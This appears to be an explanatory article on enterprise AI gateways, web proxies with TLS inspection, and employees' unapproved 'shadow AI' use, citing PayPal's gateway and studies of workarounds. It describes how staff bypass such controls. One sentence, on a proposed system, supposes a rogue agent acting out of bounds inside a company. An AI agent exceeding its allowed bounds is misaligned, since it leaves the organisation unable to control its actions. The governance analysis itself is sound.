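# Enterprise AI gateways and the control of employees' use of external AI models

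## What an AI gateway is and what it can see

An AI gateway is a system that an organisation places between its staff or software and the AI models of outside companies. Requests to the models pass through the gateway, where the organisation can log them, choose which provider answers them, remove sensitive data from them or block them. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway at the payments company PayPal that serves more than 12,000 developers and carries roughly 200 billion tokens a day (a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word).

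"AI gateway" can mean two different products. A model API gateway takes requests from programs configured to call it instead of the model provider. (An API is the interface through which one program uses another.) A web proxy carries employees' ordinary web traffic, including whatever they type into a chatbot in the browser. Employers use both to govern how staff use AI, including uses that nobody approved. Each product can govern only the uses that pass through it, and one employee's traffic can easily pass through one, both or neither.

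### Four routes from one laptop

When a claims analyst at an insurance company pastes a letter into a public chatbot in her browser, the text leaves her laptop in an encrypted request to the chatbot company's servers. If the insurer sends the laptop's web traffic through a web proxy, the request passes through that proxy. It does not pass through a model API gateway, because the chatbot's web page connects to its maker's servers and the insurer cannot configure it to connect elsewhere. An employer that wants chats to pass through a model API gateway has to offer its own chat page. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) describes how Fontys, a Dutch university, did this and put a gateway behind the page to apply its rules on access, spending and routing. Anyone there who uses the public chatbot instead still bypasses the gateway.

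Next she presses a "summarise" button in the web software where the insurer keeps its customer files. Her click goes to the software vendor, whose servers typically call a model. The insurer's web proxy carries the click, which looks much like any other use of an approved product, but it may not carry the document, because the vendor already stores it. The vendor's call to the model provider doesn't cross the insurer's network, so it can't pass through either kind of gateway, and the insurer has to rely on its contract and the product's administrative settings. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, lists such embedded features with consumer tools and personal accounts as things that reduce an organisation's view of its own AI use.

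In the afternoon she has a coding tool repair a script. The tool reads files on her laptop and sends their contents to a model provider's API. This traffic can pass through a model API gateway if someone has set the tool to call it. A web proxy can be used alongside the gateway. Anthropic notes that a corporate web proxy sits between its coding tool, Claude Code, and every server the tool contacts, including the gateway. Version checks and downloads skip the gateway and go to Anthropic. If the tool isn't set to call the gateway, prompts skip it too, and a web proxy is the only network control left.

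Last, she asks an agent, a program in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions, to compare a folder of claims with a database and write up the discrepancies. (Claude Code is also an agent and differs here only in how much happens away from the model.) The agent's requests to the model take the same route as the coding tool's, but its actions don't. It opens the folder on the laptop itself and sends the query to wherever the database is hosted. Agents often reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains that an MCP server can run on the same laptop as the agent, with no network between them. PayPal governs model calls and tool access separately, using its gateway to control which models a program may call and another system, the MCP Hub, to control which tools it may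 reach.

### The model API gateway

A model API gateway exerts control mainly by keeping the provider's key, the secret credential that identifies a paying customer, out of developers' hands. A developer presents a credential issued by the gateway, which then forwards the request with the organisation's key. Sasidharan and colleagues call this brokering. At PayPal, a leaked application configuration therefore exposes no vendor key, and the usage record for each request identifies a person or a registered application.

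Brokering prevents employees from bypassing the gateway through the company's account with the provider, because they don't have a company key. They can still buy their own subscription or key, so the employer also has to control the tool's settings. According to Anthropic, administrators can set the gateway's address in a settings file pushed to every machine, and developers cannot override it from the command line. Anthropic also offers a stricter setting that makes Claude Code reject any session pointed at another destination, including Anthropic's own servers.

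Both restrictions take effect on the laptop, inside one vendor's tool, so they do not apply to a rival coding tool or to a short script that an employee writes to call a provider with a private key. Canale and Soulis observe that most agents let the user change the route to a model with a single environment variable, a named setting that a program reads when it starts. The employer sets this variable to send a tool's requests through the gateway, but a user can change it to bypass the gateway.

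Routing a request through the gateway doesn't determine whose account it uses. Anthropic warns that if an employer sets only the gateway's address and issues no credential, requests go through the gateway but the developer's saved Claude login stays active, and the usage counts against her subscription. That login could well be for a private account.

A gateway's records also do not show how much AI use they miss. PayPal's figure of 200 billion tokens a day counts only the traffic that reached the gateway. Measuring *coverage*, the share of relevant AI use that passes through a control, requires a second measurement from outside the gateway.

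### The web proxy and decryption

A web proxy needs no configuration in the AI tool. It carries whatever the device or the office network sends through it, which on a managed laptop can be nearly all web traffic. The proxy may not be able to read all of it, because most web traffic is HTTPS, which is encrypted with TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections.

Without decryption, the proxy can see only information about the connection, not its contents. Cloudflare's *Use TLS inspection*, a guide for customers of the network company's proxy, lists user identity, device state, IP address and site name among the details that rules can still use. These details are enough to log or block a visit to a chatbot, but they don't reveal the prompt, any uploaded file or the chatbot account the user has signed in to. They don't always identify the tool either, because OpenAI routes its coding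 tool Codex through chatgpt.com, the address of its chatbot.

To read the content, the proxy has to stand in for the website. Normally a browser accepts a connection only after the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that the server belongs to, say, chatgpt.com. The signature must trace back to a certificate authority the device trusts. The employer makes the device trust the company's own authority by installing its root certificate. When the analyst opens chatgpt.com, the proxy responds with a certificate signed by the company, and her browser accepts it. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection to the real site and passes traffic between the two connections, which lets it read the unencrypted text. *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (2020) describes many enterprise gateways as working this way.

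An attacker who wanted to read someone's web traffic would use much the same technique, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA notes. Its 2017 alert, *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, points out that the laptop can then verify only its connection to the proxy, and must trust the proxy to check the real site. The US National Security Agency named abuse of the added certificate authority as the primary risk, in an advisory quoted in Schneier on Security's *The NSA Warns of TLS Inspection* (2019).

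Decryption also has limits. A device trusts the proxy only if someone has installed the company's root certificate on it, so Google Cloud's *TLS inspection overview* restricts the method to devices that the organisation administers, which excludes the analyst's own phone. Some programs are also stricter than browsers, such as ChatGPT's desktop and mobile apps, which accept only certificates on their own list, a practice known as pinning. According to OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise*, these apps do not work properly under decryption until the employer has added its certificates to that list. Cloudflare, which sells decryption, concedes that "something will always break" and advises customers to keep a list of traffic that the proxy passes through without decrypting.

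Products of this sort are older than chatbots. In 2012 the analyst firm Gartner defined the cloud access security broker (CASB), a point between an organisation's users and its cloud services where the organisation applies its security policies on who may sign in, what to encrypt, what to log and when to raise an alarm. Early CASBs handled services such as online file storage. Many include data loss prevention (DLP), software that looks for sensitive data leaving an organisation and then issues a warning, or blocks or alters the data. The AI versions developed directly from these products. Kagan and Steinberger, in *Unmasking the Unseen*, describe Cloudflare's report on employees' AI use as an overhaul of the company's existing feature for finding unapproved software, with a filter for AI applications. They add that the report requires TLS inspection, which is otherwise optional for customers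 of the proxy.

### Shadow AI, and what "unsanctioned" covers

The older problem is shadow IT. *Shadow IT*, guidance that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued in July 2023, defines it as the unknown assets used within an organisation for business purposes. The definition covers devices and cloud services, such as personal cloud storage where an employee keeps company files. Canale and Soulis prefer an academic definition based on approval, which covers anything employees use without the IT department's formal consent. Once a security team finds a chatbot in the proxy's logs, the chatbot no longer meets the NCSC's definition, but it still meets the academic one unless the IT department approves it.

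Shadow AI is the use of AI tools, accounts or features for work without the employer's approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports that by September 2026 the NCSC defined it similarly, as AI technology outside an organisation's approved systems and processes, and treated it as a form of shadow IT. In its 2023 guidance, the NCSC attributes shadow IT mostly to people who cannot get a task done with the tools they have, and only rarely to malice.

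"Unsanctioned" can mean three things here, and they make very different demands on a gateway.

Employees may use a tool that has not been approved. A web proxy can handle this without decryption if the site's name is on its list, but maintaining such a list takes work. Canale and Soulis compiled 184 entries for the addresses of language-model services, including aggregators that resell many providers' models. They also warn of relays that offer a provider's API under an arbitrary, innocuous-looking domain.

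An employee may also use an approved tool through a personal account, outside the employer's contract and settings. The site's name is the same for personal and company accounts, so the proxy needs the provider's help to tell them apart. The employer sets the proxy to decrypt each request to ChatGPT and add a line listing the company's permitted workspaces. OpenAI then filters out every other workspace, including personal ones. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes the same arrangement for Claude, which also covers API keys, so a developer's private key stops working on the company network. OpenAI describes gaps in this method. People can use ChatGPT without logging in, and preventing that requires a separate block on certain web addresses. An employer that cannot manage the certificate lists in the desktop and mobile apps can block the apps'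 domains, but that also shuts out company accounts. On a home connection that does not run through the company's proxy, nothing adds the line, and a personal account works as usual.

Finally, an employee may use an approved tool through the company account but give it data that the employer hasn't approved for that tool. Our analyst may be allowed to draft letters with a chatbot but not to give it a claimant's medical file. The site and the account are both approved, so the proxy or gateway has to recognise the data itself. PayPal sets a separate DLP policy for each use case, because use cases differ in what counts as sensitive and in how many false alarms people will tolerate. Sasidharan and colleagues say that detection there is probabilistic and reduces exposure without eliminating it.

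### Four conditions

Any of these controls can change what happens only if an employee's use of AI reaches the control, the control detects what matters in that use, a rule acts on what it detects, and someone responds to the alert.

Kagan and Steinberger describe a junior engineer who pastes part of a proprietary algorithm into a public chatbot and asks for faster code. They call the scenario real but name no company, and they write that DLP "could have saved our poor junior engineer". For that to work, the engineer's device would have had to send its traffic through the proxy. The proxy would also have had to decrypt the request and recognise a few dozen lines of code as a company secret, which is much harder than spotting a card number.

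Blocking also depends on the rule in force. In the workflow that Kagan and Steinberger recommend, DLP blocking applies to applications still under review, while for approved ones they suggest logging and perhaps some specific data rules. Had the chatbot been on the approved list, the result might have been only a log entry. Administrators of PayPal's gateway similarly, and sensibly, introduce new controls in "shadow mode", in which the gateway evaluates a rule and records the outcome but blocks nothing.

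The last condition is easy to forget when a block is automatic. The engineer still wants faster code, and if nobody offers him an approved tool, he can retype the question on his phone, where no controls apply.

Because a control needs all four, good performance on one does not make up for poor performance on another. If half of the prompts that contain secrets pass through a proxy, and its filter detects nine in ten of those, it detects only 45 in every hundred overall. What happens to those 45 then depends on the rule.

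Practitioners disagree about how best to manage employees' use of external AI models. Some favour control at the gateway. Sasidharan and colleagues argue from PayPal's experience that a single governed entry point provides attribution, budgets and data protection that separate connections to each provider could not. Others think good approved tools matter more than restriction. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, told organisations in September 2026 that they "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools" and should talk openly with staff about the tools they want, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Canale and Soulis argue for control on the employee's device because network equipment misses which program on a laptop opened a connection, anything the laptop does away from the corporate network, and every prompt to a model that runs on the laptop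 itself.

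## The case for the gateway as the main control point

The argument for putting control at the gateway starts from the observation that large companies seldom buy AI from only one provider. At PayPal, engineers, product teams and customer-facing voice support all depend on outside models. Sasidharan and colleagues write that the best model for a task can change within weeks.

If every team connects to every provider directly, each connection has its own key, log and bill. Nobody can cancel all the keys from one place or reliably trace a call to the person who authorised it. A program written for one vendor's request format needs new code before it can use another's. Costs are spread across separate keys, so a department head can't cap them. Each team also protects data in its own way, or not at all.

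With a single path, every request carries an identity that the company issued, and a rule written once applies to everyone. A shared path also makes later changes cheaper. In Cloudflare's *The AI engineering stack we built internally* (2026), engineers describe putting one small program in front of their gateway from the first day. They could then add per-user attribution and permission checks without touching the settings on anyone's laptop. (Cloudflare sells the products involved.)

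The gateway can serve as the main control point only if employees have to use it. If a team can keep its own API key, the finance department still has to add up separate bills and the security team still has to search two sets of logs. On this view, the company should route approved use through the gateway and block direct access to the providers. A defender can add that staff lose little, since the gateway gives them many models without requiring them to open an account with each vendor.

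PayPal's gateway, called Cosmos, shows in unusual detail what one path can do for the requests that take it.

### One request through PayPal's gateway

Suppose the insurer in the earlier example ran a copy of Cosmos, and the claims analyst's coding tool sent it a request to repair a script. The request arrives at Envoy, an open-source proxy to which PayPal has added two main parts. One is the control service, a separate program that makes decisions that require looking up information, such as who the caller is and what she has spent. The other is a filter inside Envoy that works on the answer itself, for example by converting it from one vendor's format to another. PayPal split the work this way because an answer can arrive in thousands of small pieces, and consulting a separate program about each piece would slow the answer down.

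Envoy holds the request until it has fully arrived, because the model's name is in the body. The control service then authenticates the caller. The analyst's tool presents a personal access token tied to her corporate identity. A business application would present its own credential, and the gateway would attribute the usage to the application.

Next the control service looks up the model in a registry that lists where each model runs, the formats it accepts and its price. The service checks whether the analyst may use that model, and only then obtains a credential for the provider. Depending on the provider, the gateway may use a credential specific to the person or the gateway's own identity with a cloud company, rather than a company-wide key. For an application, it may use a short-lived credential that works only for that application.

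The control service checks rate and spending limits after it has the credential but before it sends anything to the provider. For some uses, it also searches the prompt for sensitive data.

The filter then translates the request into the format the model expects, and translates the answer back. The analyst's tool can therefore use Anthropic's format with a model that expects OpenAI's, and nobody has to change the tool. The filter reads the token count as the answer streams through. When the answer ends, the control service calculates the price and adds it to her spending.

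Finally, Envoy writes a usage record with the caller, the model, the tokens, the cost and the outcome. PayPal's earlier version queued these records in memory and silently lost some when the queue filled up, a server shut down or a user disconnected before the answer finished. Envoy's own log has an entry for every request, including those the gateway refuses or the user abandons. A crash can still lose a few seconds of entries, but the company now knows roughly how much it can lose. The case for attribution depends on reliable records, because an auditor who finds no record of a request needs to know whether the request never happened or the gateway dropped the record.

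### Who may use a model

PayPal's administrators restrict a model by naming company leaders. An employee counts as part of a leader's organisation if that leader is anywhere above her in the reporting chain, which the gateway takes from the staff directory.

Suppose the insurer has an expensive model called Atlas. An administrator puts Ruiz, the head of claims, on Atlas's deny list but exempts one fraud investigator who works under her. The analyst reports to a team manager, who reports to Ruiz. When the analyst's tool requests Atlas, the gateway blocks the request because Ruiz is in the analyst's reporting chain and the analyst has no exemption. It allows the investigator's request.

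In March the insurer moves the analyst's team to Lindqvist, the head of data. Personnel staff update the directory, and nobody edits the Atlas rule. Once the gateway has the new reporting chain, Ruiz is no longer above the analyst, so her request passes this check too. The gateway also uses the reporting chain to apply spending limits. If the administrator had listed teams instead, someone would have had to remember to update the list, and until then people who moved under Ruiz would have kept their access. The drawback is that mistakes in the staff directory lead to mistakes in access.

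Passing this check may not be enough to use a model. A platform administrator can close a model to a business unit. The unit's own administrator can also switch a model off for colleagues, but can't reopen one that the platform administrator has closed. If Lindqvist's unit has switched Atlas off, the analyst still can't use it. The main exception is a pilot (a trial with an end date), whose own lists can override the usual rules for the people enrolled.

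When the gateway refuses the analyst's request, she gets an HTTP 404 response with the message "model not found or not available". She would get the same response if she had misspelt the model's name. If forbidden models produced a different response, anyone with a valid token could try likely names and discover that the company was testing a model it had not announced. The gateway logs the real reason for the refusal so that its operators can see it. The drawback is that honest users like the analyst can't tell from the message whether to correct their spelling or ask for access.

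### Whether the budget allows it

Cosmos keeps a running total of each person's spending on each model, by day, week and month. To apply a limit, it adds up the totals for the models that the limit covers and divides by the amount allowed:

utilisation = spending on covered models in the current period ÷ limit

When the result reaches 1, the gateway blocks further requests to those models.

Suppose the insurer limits each person to a total of $200 a month across two models, Atlas and Borealis, and the analyst may now use both. She has spent $131 on Atlas and $68 on Borealis, $199 in all. The limit does not cover a third model, Cedar. Her next requests would go as follows.

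| Request | Spending that counts | Limit | Utilisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | $199.00 | $200 | 99.5% | Sent; costs $1.60 |
| Borealis | $200.60 | $200 | 100.3% | Blocked |
| Cedar | none | none | none | Sent |
| Borealis, after her unit wins approval for a higher limit | $200.60 | $300 | 66.9% | Sent |

The Atlas request takes the employee over her spending limit because the gateway can't calculate the price until the answer is complete. She can still use Cedar because the limit blocks only the group of models it covers. This seems sensible for governance as well as productivity, since an employee who loses every approved model at once has more reason to open a private account.

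A new limit also counts money spent before it existed. If on the 20th an administrator introduces a $120 monthly cap on Atlas alone, the analyst has already spent $132.60, or 110.5% of the cap, and the gateway blocks her next Atlas request. Her unit's higher limit doesn't exempt her, because it covers the two models together. This is one reason PayPal tests new limits in shadow mode or on a pilot group before enforcing them.

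These rules apply to developers and to people who reach models through an internal platform. PayPal governs the traffic of business applications separately, through each application's registration.

### When part of the gateway breaks

PayPal's engineers decided for each component whether a fault should stop requests or let them through. Access control and data protection fail closed. Envoy rejects the request if the control service is down. The control service denies access if it can't evaluate an access rule, and if it can't finish checking a prompt for sensitive data, it doesn't send it. Sasidharan and colleagues reason that a rule which silently stops applying during an outage "is not a rule". Anyone who could cause the outage could also get round the rule.

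The service that collects metrics fails open, because a company loses more by stopping everyone's work than by missing some measurements. When a spending limit is in force, an error blocks the request, but in shadow mode the gateway only logs the error.

If the gateway can't load an updated set of policies, it keeps the last version that worked. This avoids an outage, but a ban that an administrator has just saved may not be in force yet. PayPal's management system therefore shows administrators the saved version and the enforced version separately.

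Failing closed is tolerable only if failures are rare. PayPal reports 99.999% availability on an internal measure. If that figure measures uptime, it allows about five minutes of downtime a year. But failing closed blocks only requests sent through the gateway. During an outage, the analyst can still open a public chatbot in her browser unless another control stops her.

### Scale and speed

PayPal's production figures are strong evidence against the usual engineering objection to a single path, that it will be slow or unable to handle a large company's traffic. In September 2026 PayPal's gateway offered more than 100 models and served 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses, including voice support with over 2,000 simultaneous calls. The busiest application peaked at 60,000 requests a minute.

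The 200 billion tokens a day cover all of this, including the applications that PayPal's customers use, so dividing them by the number of developers would give a poor estimate of how much AI a developer uses.

Sasidharan and colleagues also measured the delay that the gateway adds. They put it in front of a simulated model that always took 110 milliseconds to respond and subtracted that time from the total. With two instances of the gateway handling more than 2,200 requests a second, the median delay was 4 milliseconds, and 99 percent of requests were delayed by 11 milliseconds or less. No request failed, and doubling the number of requests did not change the delay.

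The test was easier than production in several ways. All the simulated users shared one credential, so the control service could authenticate them from its memory. The machine generating the requests was in the same cluster as the gateway. Timing stopped when the answer began, so it excluded the time spent translating the answer. Sasidharan and colleagues list the measured steps as authentication, model lookup, credential brokering and rewriting the request. They make no claim about loads heavier than those they tested, and they caution that delay in production varies with the policies and features a workload uses. A check for sensitive data would presumably add more delay.

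Even so, a large model often takes seconds to answer, so few people would notice a gateway delay ten times the measured median. A delay of that size would still be a poor reason for a company to let its teams connect to models directly.

The paper has less evidence on whether centralising made PayPal safer. Sasidharan and colleagues describe the faults of direct connections but don't compare leaked keys, misuse or spending before and after. The migration they document was also from an older PayPal gateway to the new one. They placed Envoy in front of the existing service and moved functions across one at a time, so no team had to change its programs. Other companies replacing a gateway can learn a lot from this. The paper has no example of the harder job of collecting keys from teams that all hold their own.

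### How other companies' gateways compare

Okta, which sells sign-in and identity software, built a gateway on LiteLLM, an open-source program for routing requests to models. Engineers call the gateway from their code, and other employees use it through an internal chat page. It therefore covers ordinary office use more directly than the PayPal system, whose documented users are mainly developers and applications.

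Okta places more of the control at sign-in. Employees need a company account, phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and an Okta-managed device, and they lose access automatically when they leave the company. Okta also designed the gateway to remove names, email addresses and phone numbers from every prompt, whereas PayPal applies such checks only to uses that require them.

The device rule prevents unmanaged laptops from using the gateway, but it doesn't stop managed laptops from bypassing the gateway to reach external AI models.

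Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Southeast Asia, also brokers credentials. Staff can get a key for experiments through a Slack bot, and more than 3,000 have asked for one. These keys last a few days and work only in a test environment. To put an application into production, a team has to submit a short proposal and a checklist for review. Grab thus gets a human decision about each new use, which automatic checks on individual requests would not provide.

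These companies log different things. Grab stores the full request and response, so an investigator can read what someone sent. PayPal lists the caller, the model and the cost among the fields in its usage record, but not the text of the prompt. Okta sends a log of every interaction to its security team. Cloudflare replaces the employee's email address with a random identifier before the request reaches its gateway, which keeps the name out of the gateway's logs. All four companies can attribute spending, but some can reconstruct a leak better than others, and the records that would help most with a leak are also the most intrusive for staff.

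Okta's description is much weaker evidence than PayPal's. It has no measurements of delay, errors or missed data, and it also advertises Okta's products. Still, it describes a gateway in use, as do the accounts from PayPal, Grab and Cloudflare.

In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) propose AGIL, a system that would discover unapproved AI tools, score each interaction for risk and permit, alter or block it within 100 milliseconds. They state that nobody has built a prototype, so the 100 milliseconds is a target and can't be compared with PayPal's 11. They test the design on paper against three incidents and estimate, for instance, that it would stop a rogue agent inside a company in under a second. That estimate assumes that the agent's action would pass through the system and that the system would recognise it as out of bounds. A trial would need to establish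 both. The proposal is a useful list of what an ambitious gateway might do, but it adds no evidence that gateways work.

### Use that never reaches the gateway

Sasidharan and colleagues write that "governed AI traffic now flows through one mediated entry point", but this would be true no matter how much ungoverned traffic bypassed the gateway. They don't estimate the amount of ungoverned traffic or say that PayPal blocks direct access to providers.

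Okta makes a larger claim, that centralising its traffic to language models gives it "100% visibility into AI usage". It doesn't report looking for AI use outside the gateway, and the claim is only true if there is none.

Other articles from Okta make that assumption hard to accept. *How we built an AI-first culture at Okta* (Prince, 2026) repeats that all external AI traffic passes through the gateway, but also describes the company-wide launch of Gemini in Google's office software and of an AI assistant in Zoom. It doesn't say that either uses the gateway, and such features normally bypass it, as the "summarise" button in the insurer's customer software does. *Move fast and secure everything* (Prince, 2026) reports that shadow AI was a concern at Okta and had come to include people using approved tools in unauthorised ways. Okta also found approved vendors using AI services that Okta had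 prohibited. "All external AI traffic" probably means all traffic from the tools that Okta connected to the gateway.

In *Part 1*, an article on its agent framework, Grab says that every model call across the company goes through one gateway. That may well be right for the services Grab runs, but showing that no employee uses a private chatbot account would take a different kind of evidence.

A company can't use a large token count at the gateway to estimate what employees send elsewhere. Imagine that 1,000 PayPal employees each paste a confidential letter of 500 tokens into a private chatbot every day. That is 500,000 tokens, or one for every 400,000 that pass through the gateway. Measured in tokens, the gateway's coverage would look almost perfect, even though 1,000 confidential letters left the company each day. A damaging disclosure may take very few tokens compared with the enormous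 number that coding agents use. To measure the risk, a company would have to count people or sensitive documents rather than tokens.

Cloudflare reports 47.95 million AI messages and 20.18 million gateway requests. These counts don't establish that the gateway carried 42% of use, because messages and requests are different units, and Cloudflare dates the message count to the last 30 days in one place and to a period of about ten weeks in another.

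ZenML's *Building a Secure and Scalable LLM Gateway for Financial Services* reports that around 80% of language-model traffic at Wealthsimple, a Canadian investment company, went through the company's gateway in 2024 and the rest went directly to providers. ZenML, which sells software for running AI systems, is summarising another company's experience and doesn't explain how the traffic was measured. If the figure is roughly right, a fifth of the traffic that Wealthsimple could detect still bypassed a gateway that was free to staff and offered a choice of models. Any use on private phones would be additional. Wealthsimple had also sent Slack reminders to employees who visited ChatGPT, but dropped them in 2024 because people had learned to ignore them.

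A defender of the gateway can fairly reply that Wealthsimple only nudged people, while the argument calls for blocking.

### Blocking direct access

Blocking direct connections to model providers is fairly simple on the company's own servers. Administrators can configure the network so that only the gateway can connect to them. If a developer puts a private key into an application, the key then won't work in production.

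Laptops are harder to control because employees need the open web. The web proxy can block the addresses that programs use to call models, but as the earlier examples showed, no list of addresses is complete. The employer may also want staff to use the company's ChatGPT or Claude accounts in the browser. It then can't block those sites and has to rely on the list of permitted organisations that the proxy adds to each request.

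According to Anthropic's documentation, Anthropic rejects a request if the proxy sends an empty or malformed version of that list, but doesn't restrict a request that arrives without one. Traffic that bypasses the proxy is therefore unrestricted. Anthropic could hardly do otherwise, since a request without a list looks the same as one from any ordinary customer.

Anthropic suggests that administrators test the restriction by temporarily permitting only an organisation that isn't theirs, then checking that Claude blocks access from their own account. The test uses a browser that routes through the proxy, so passing it doesn't show how many of the company's laptops send their traffic through it.

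The gateway's control also depends on the settings on employees' laptops. At Cloudflare, employees' machines hold no provider keys, and one command configures a coding tool to use the gateway. But Cloudflare also says that an employee's local settings always take priority over the shared ones. This lets engineers adapt their tools, and probably also lets them change the gateway setting. Cloudflare doesn't say in the post whether its network would block an engineer who pointed the tool at a provider and used their own key.

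The argument for a single mandatory path is much stronger for a company's applications than for its employees. An application runs on servers whose outgoing connections the company controls, and it uses credentials the company gives it. An employee can bypass the gateway with a phone, a home connection and perhaps a private subscription. The company can still make the gateway the only way for employees to use its own accounts with model providers, which is worth doing just to attribute usage and manage budgets. Whether employees then use the gateway for most of their work depends partly on how well it meets their needs.

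## The case for approved tools before restrictions

An employee who can do her job well with the tools her employer provides has little reason to open a private AI account. People who want approved tools to come before restrictions therefore see shadow AI mainly as a sign of unmet need. A public chatbot can summarise a letter or fix a script in a minute, and the company offers nothing as good. If the company blocks the chatbot, the employee still has the work to do and can use the chatbot on her phone or at home, where the company's web proxy doesn't even log the visit.

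This argument depends on why employees use unapproved AI, what they do when their employer blocks it, and whether a good approved tool replaces it. The evidence on the first question is much better than on the other two.

### Why employees work around security rules

Security researchers were studying these motives long before chatbots. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees' decisions depended mainly on the burdens and benefits of compliance to them personally, both experienced and expected. The researchers found that employees would put up with only so much trouble before their compliance declined, and they called this limit the "compliance budget".

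Suppose the claims analyst at the insurer already changes her password every month, encrypts attachments and logs in again after every break. The insurer then requires her to submit a form two days before using AI on a document. She might have tolerated the form on its own, but the other rules have already used up most of her patience. On this account, the same AI rule could work in one company and fail in another that asks more of its staff.

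The budget idea is compatible with some restrictions. Beautement and colleagues recommend using the budget where compliance matters most, which favours a few rules that staff will follow over many that they won't.

Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, analysed the reasons 126 employees gave for breaking security policies. The main reason was that they saw security as conflicting with productive work, and a survey of 1,256 employees supported this. They also found that enforcement created tension and bad feeling towards security.

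A year later, *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) drew on 118 interviews at one multinational company. Earlier research had sorted employees into those who comply and those who don't. The interviews pointed to a third response, shadow security, in which employees who cared about security but thought they couldn't follow the official policy made up an alternative that fitted their work better. An analyst who replaces a claimant's name with initials before pasting a letter into a public chatbot would be doing much the same. She is breaking the rule while trying to protect the claimant, perhaps less effectively than she thinks. Security staff usually can't see such workarounds, so they can't correct them or learn from them.

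Angela Sasse of University College London co-wrote all three studies, so they are not fully independent. They also rely mostly on people's explanations of their own rule-breaking, and most people would rather blame a deadline than admit carelessness. Still, evidence from several companies and a sizeable survey supports the finding that employees tend to break rules that obstruct their work, and the NCSC later explained shadow IT in the same way.

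The case for tolerating shadow IT while learning from it may not transfer fully to AI. Shadow IT often leaves something to find, such as a device or an installed program. The literature review in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* cites several studies arguing that shadow AI is different because employees need only type or paste into a prompt, with immediate effects that are difficult to reverse. Tolerating a workaround is therefore riskier when it involves sending documents to an outside model.

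### Unapproved AI in critical infrastructure

The same paper tests how well the older explanation fits AI. Between December 2025 and April 2026, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 leaders at 27 organisations that provide water, energy or communications services. In interviews lasting 45 to 60 minutes, they asked about informal AI use that the leaders had seen or suspected, the risks it created and how the organisations were responding. The researchers recruited people through professional networks and don't present the sample as statistically representative.

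Leaders at 26 of the organisations described shadow AI as common but rarely attributed it to malice. They said employees were using it to draft reports, summarise regulations and prepare slides under time pressure. Old internal systems could make this work harder, and one organisation had databases from the 1980s. Approved tools were slow to arrive, partly because some organisations plan and budget in four- or five-year cycles. Unlike employees' free accounts, approved tools also cost the employer money.

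These causes fit the idea of unmet need, but the leaders also named others that fit it less well. Public chatbots are already on employees' phones. Some executives were so enthusiastic about AI that staff took it as permission to experiment. Many organisations had trained people to handle data carefully without mentioning shadow AI. An employee who believes she has permission isn't working around a rule, and a clear explanation of the policy might change her behaviour more cheaply than a new tool would.

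Providing approved tools, most often Microsoft Copilot, was nonetheless one of the main responses. One leader predicted that "by giving people a common tool, they'll use shadow AI less". Leaders generally thought approved tools reduced risk, but staff also kept using public tools, particularly where they found that the approved tool lacked functions or was hard to get. Habit was another reason. At one organisation, people had been using ChatGPT before the policies came in, and "the inertia of that has continued".

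Supporters of approved tools can reply that these tools weren't good enough, which may often be true. But if every case of continued shadow AI is taken to show that the approved tool was inadequate, no result could count against the claim. Testing it requires a standard for "good enough" that doesn't depend on whether shadow AI disappears. Wealthsimple's free gateway was a good offer by most ordinary standards, but some traffic reportedly still bypassed it.

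Approved tools can also lead to unsanctioned use. One leader described employees using approved technology, with data they had permission to see, "in ways that hadn't been assessed or approved". Another worried that an AI analysis could reveal a colleague's salary without breaking any access rule. This can happen because permissions apply to individual files, but the model combines their contents. A budget spreadsheet, a staff list and an old email may each look harmless on its own, but a model that reads all three can infer a salary.

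Software vendors add to the problem by switching on new AI features in products that a company has already approved. Staff then try these features before the security team has assessed them. An employer that rolls out Copilot may therefore see less use of private accounts but more use of unassessed features in company accounts. This is probably more acceptable, since the data stays under a contract, but the employer still has to manage it.

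### Where people go after a block

Some of the most direct evidence that bans move AI use elsewhere comes from employees who worked around them. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, three participants worked under total bans on generative AI and used it anyway on personal laptops, but not on company devices. One described a choice between using AI "behind the scenes" and risking being slower. Another participant, who sometimes manages colleagues, had "turned a blind eye" to such use a few times and expected to keep doing so.

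The three disabled professionals interviewed have an unusually strong reason to want AI. One described being unable to press a series of keys to find a chat message while everyone in a meeting waited. The interviews show that bans can move AI use to devices the employer can't see, but three people from a group with special needs can't show how often this happens. The interviews also show that a general ban may remove something a disabled employee relies on to keep up, which a security team could easily miss.

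Several leaders in the Australian study warned that heavy-handed controls would push people onto personal devices. "We can't see it at all and we can't have those conversations," one said of use after a ban. The prediction is sensible and comes from someone who knows the organisation, but if leaders can't see use on private phones, they can't know how much of it moved there.

The researchers also found several publications that criticise outright bans for driving AI use underground, but noted that much of the writing on remedies is prescriptive and that few studies use data from real organisations. The fact that people often repeat the claim therefore doesn't show that it has been well tested.

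The one organisation that reported no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively. The restrictions may have stopped the use, or staff may have moved it to phones and home computers, where the organisation couldn't see it. The interview fits both explanations, because a leader would observe the same thing at work either way. An anonymous staff survey about AI use on personal devices would help show which is right.

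The two sides may also be measuring different things. Suppose 100 of the insurer's employees paste work documents into a public chatbot on their laptops, and the insurer blocks it. Sixty stop and forty switch to their phones. Fewer documents now leave the company, as the supporters of blocking expected. But the insurer, which could see all 100 users before, can now see none, as their opponents expected. Whether the block made the company safer depends on which documents the remaining forty send, and on whether anyone was using the logs to prevent harm.

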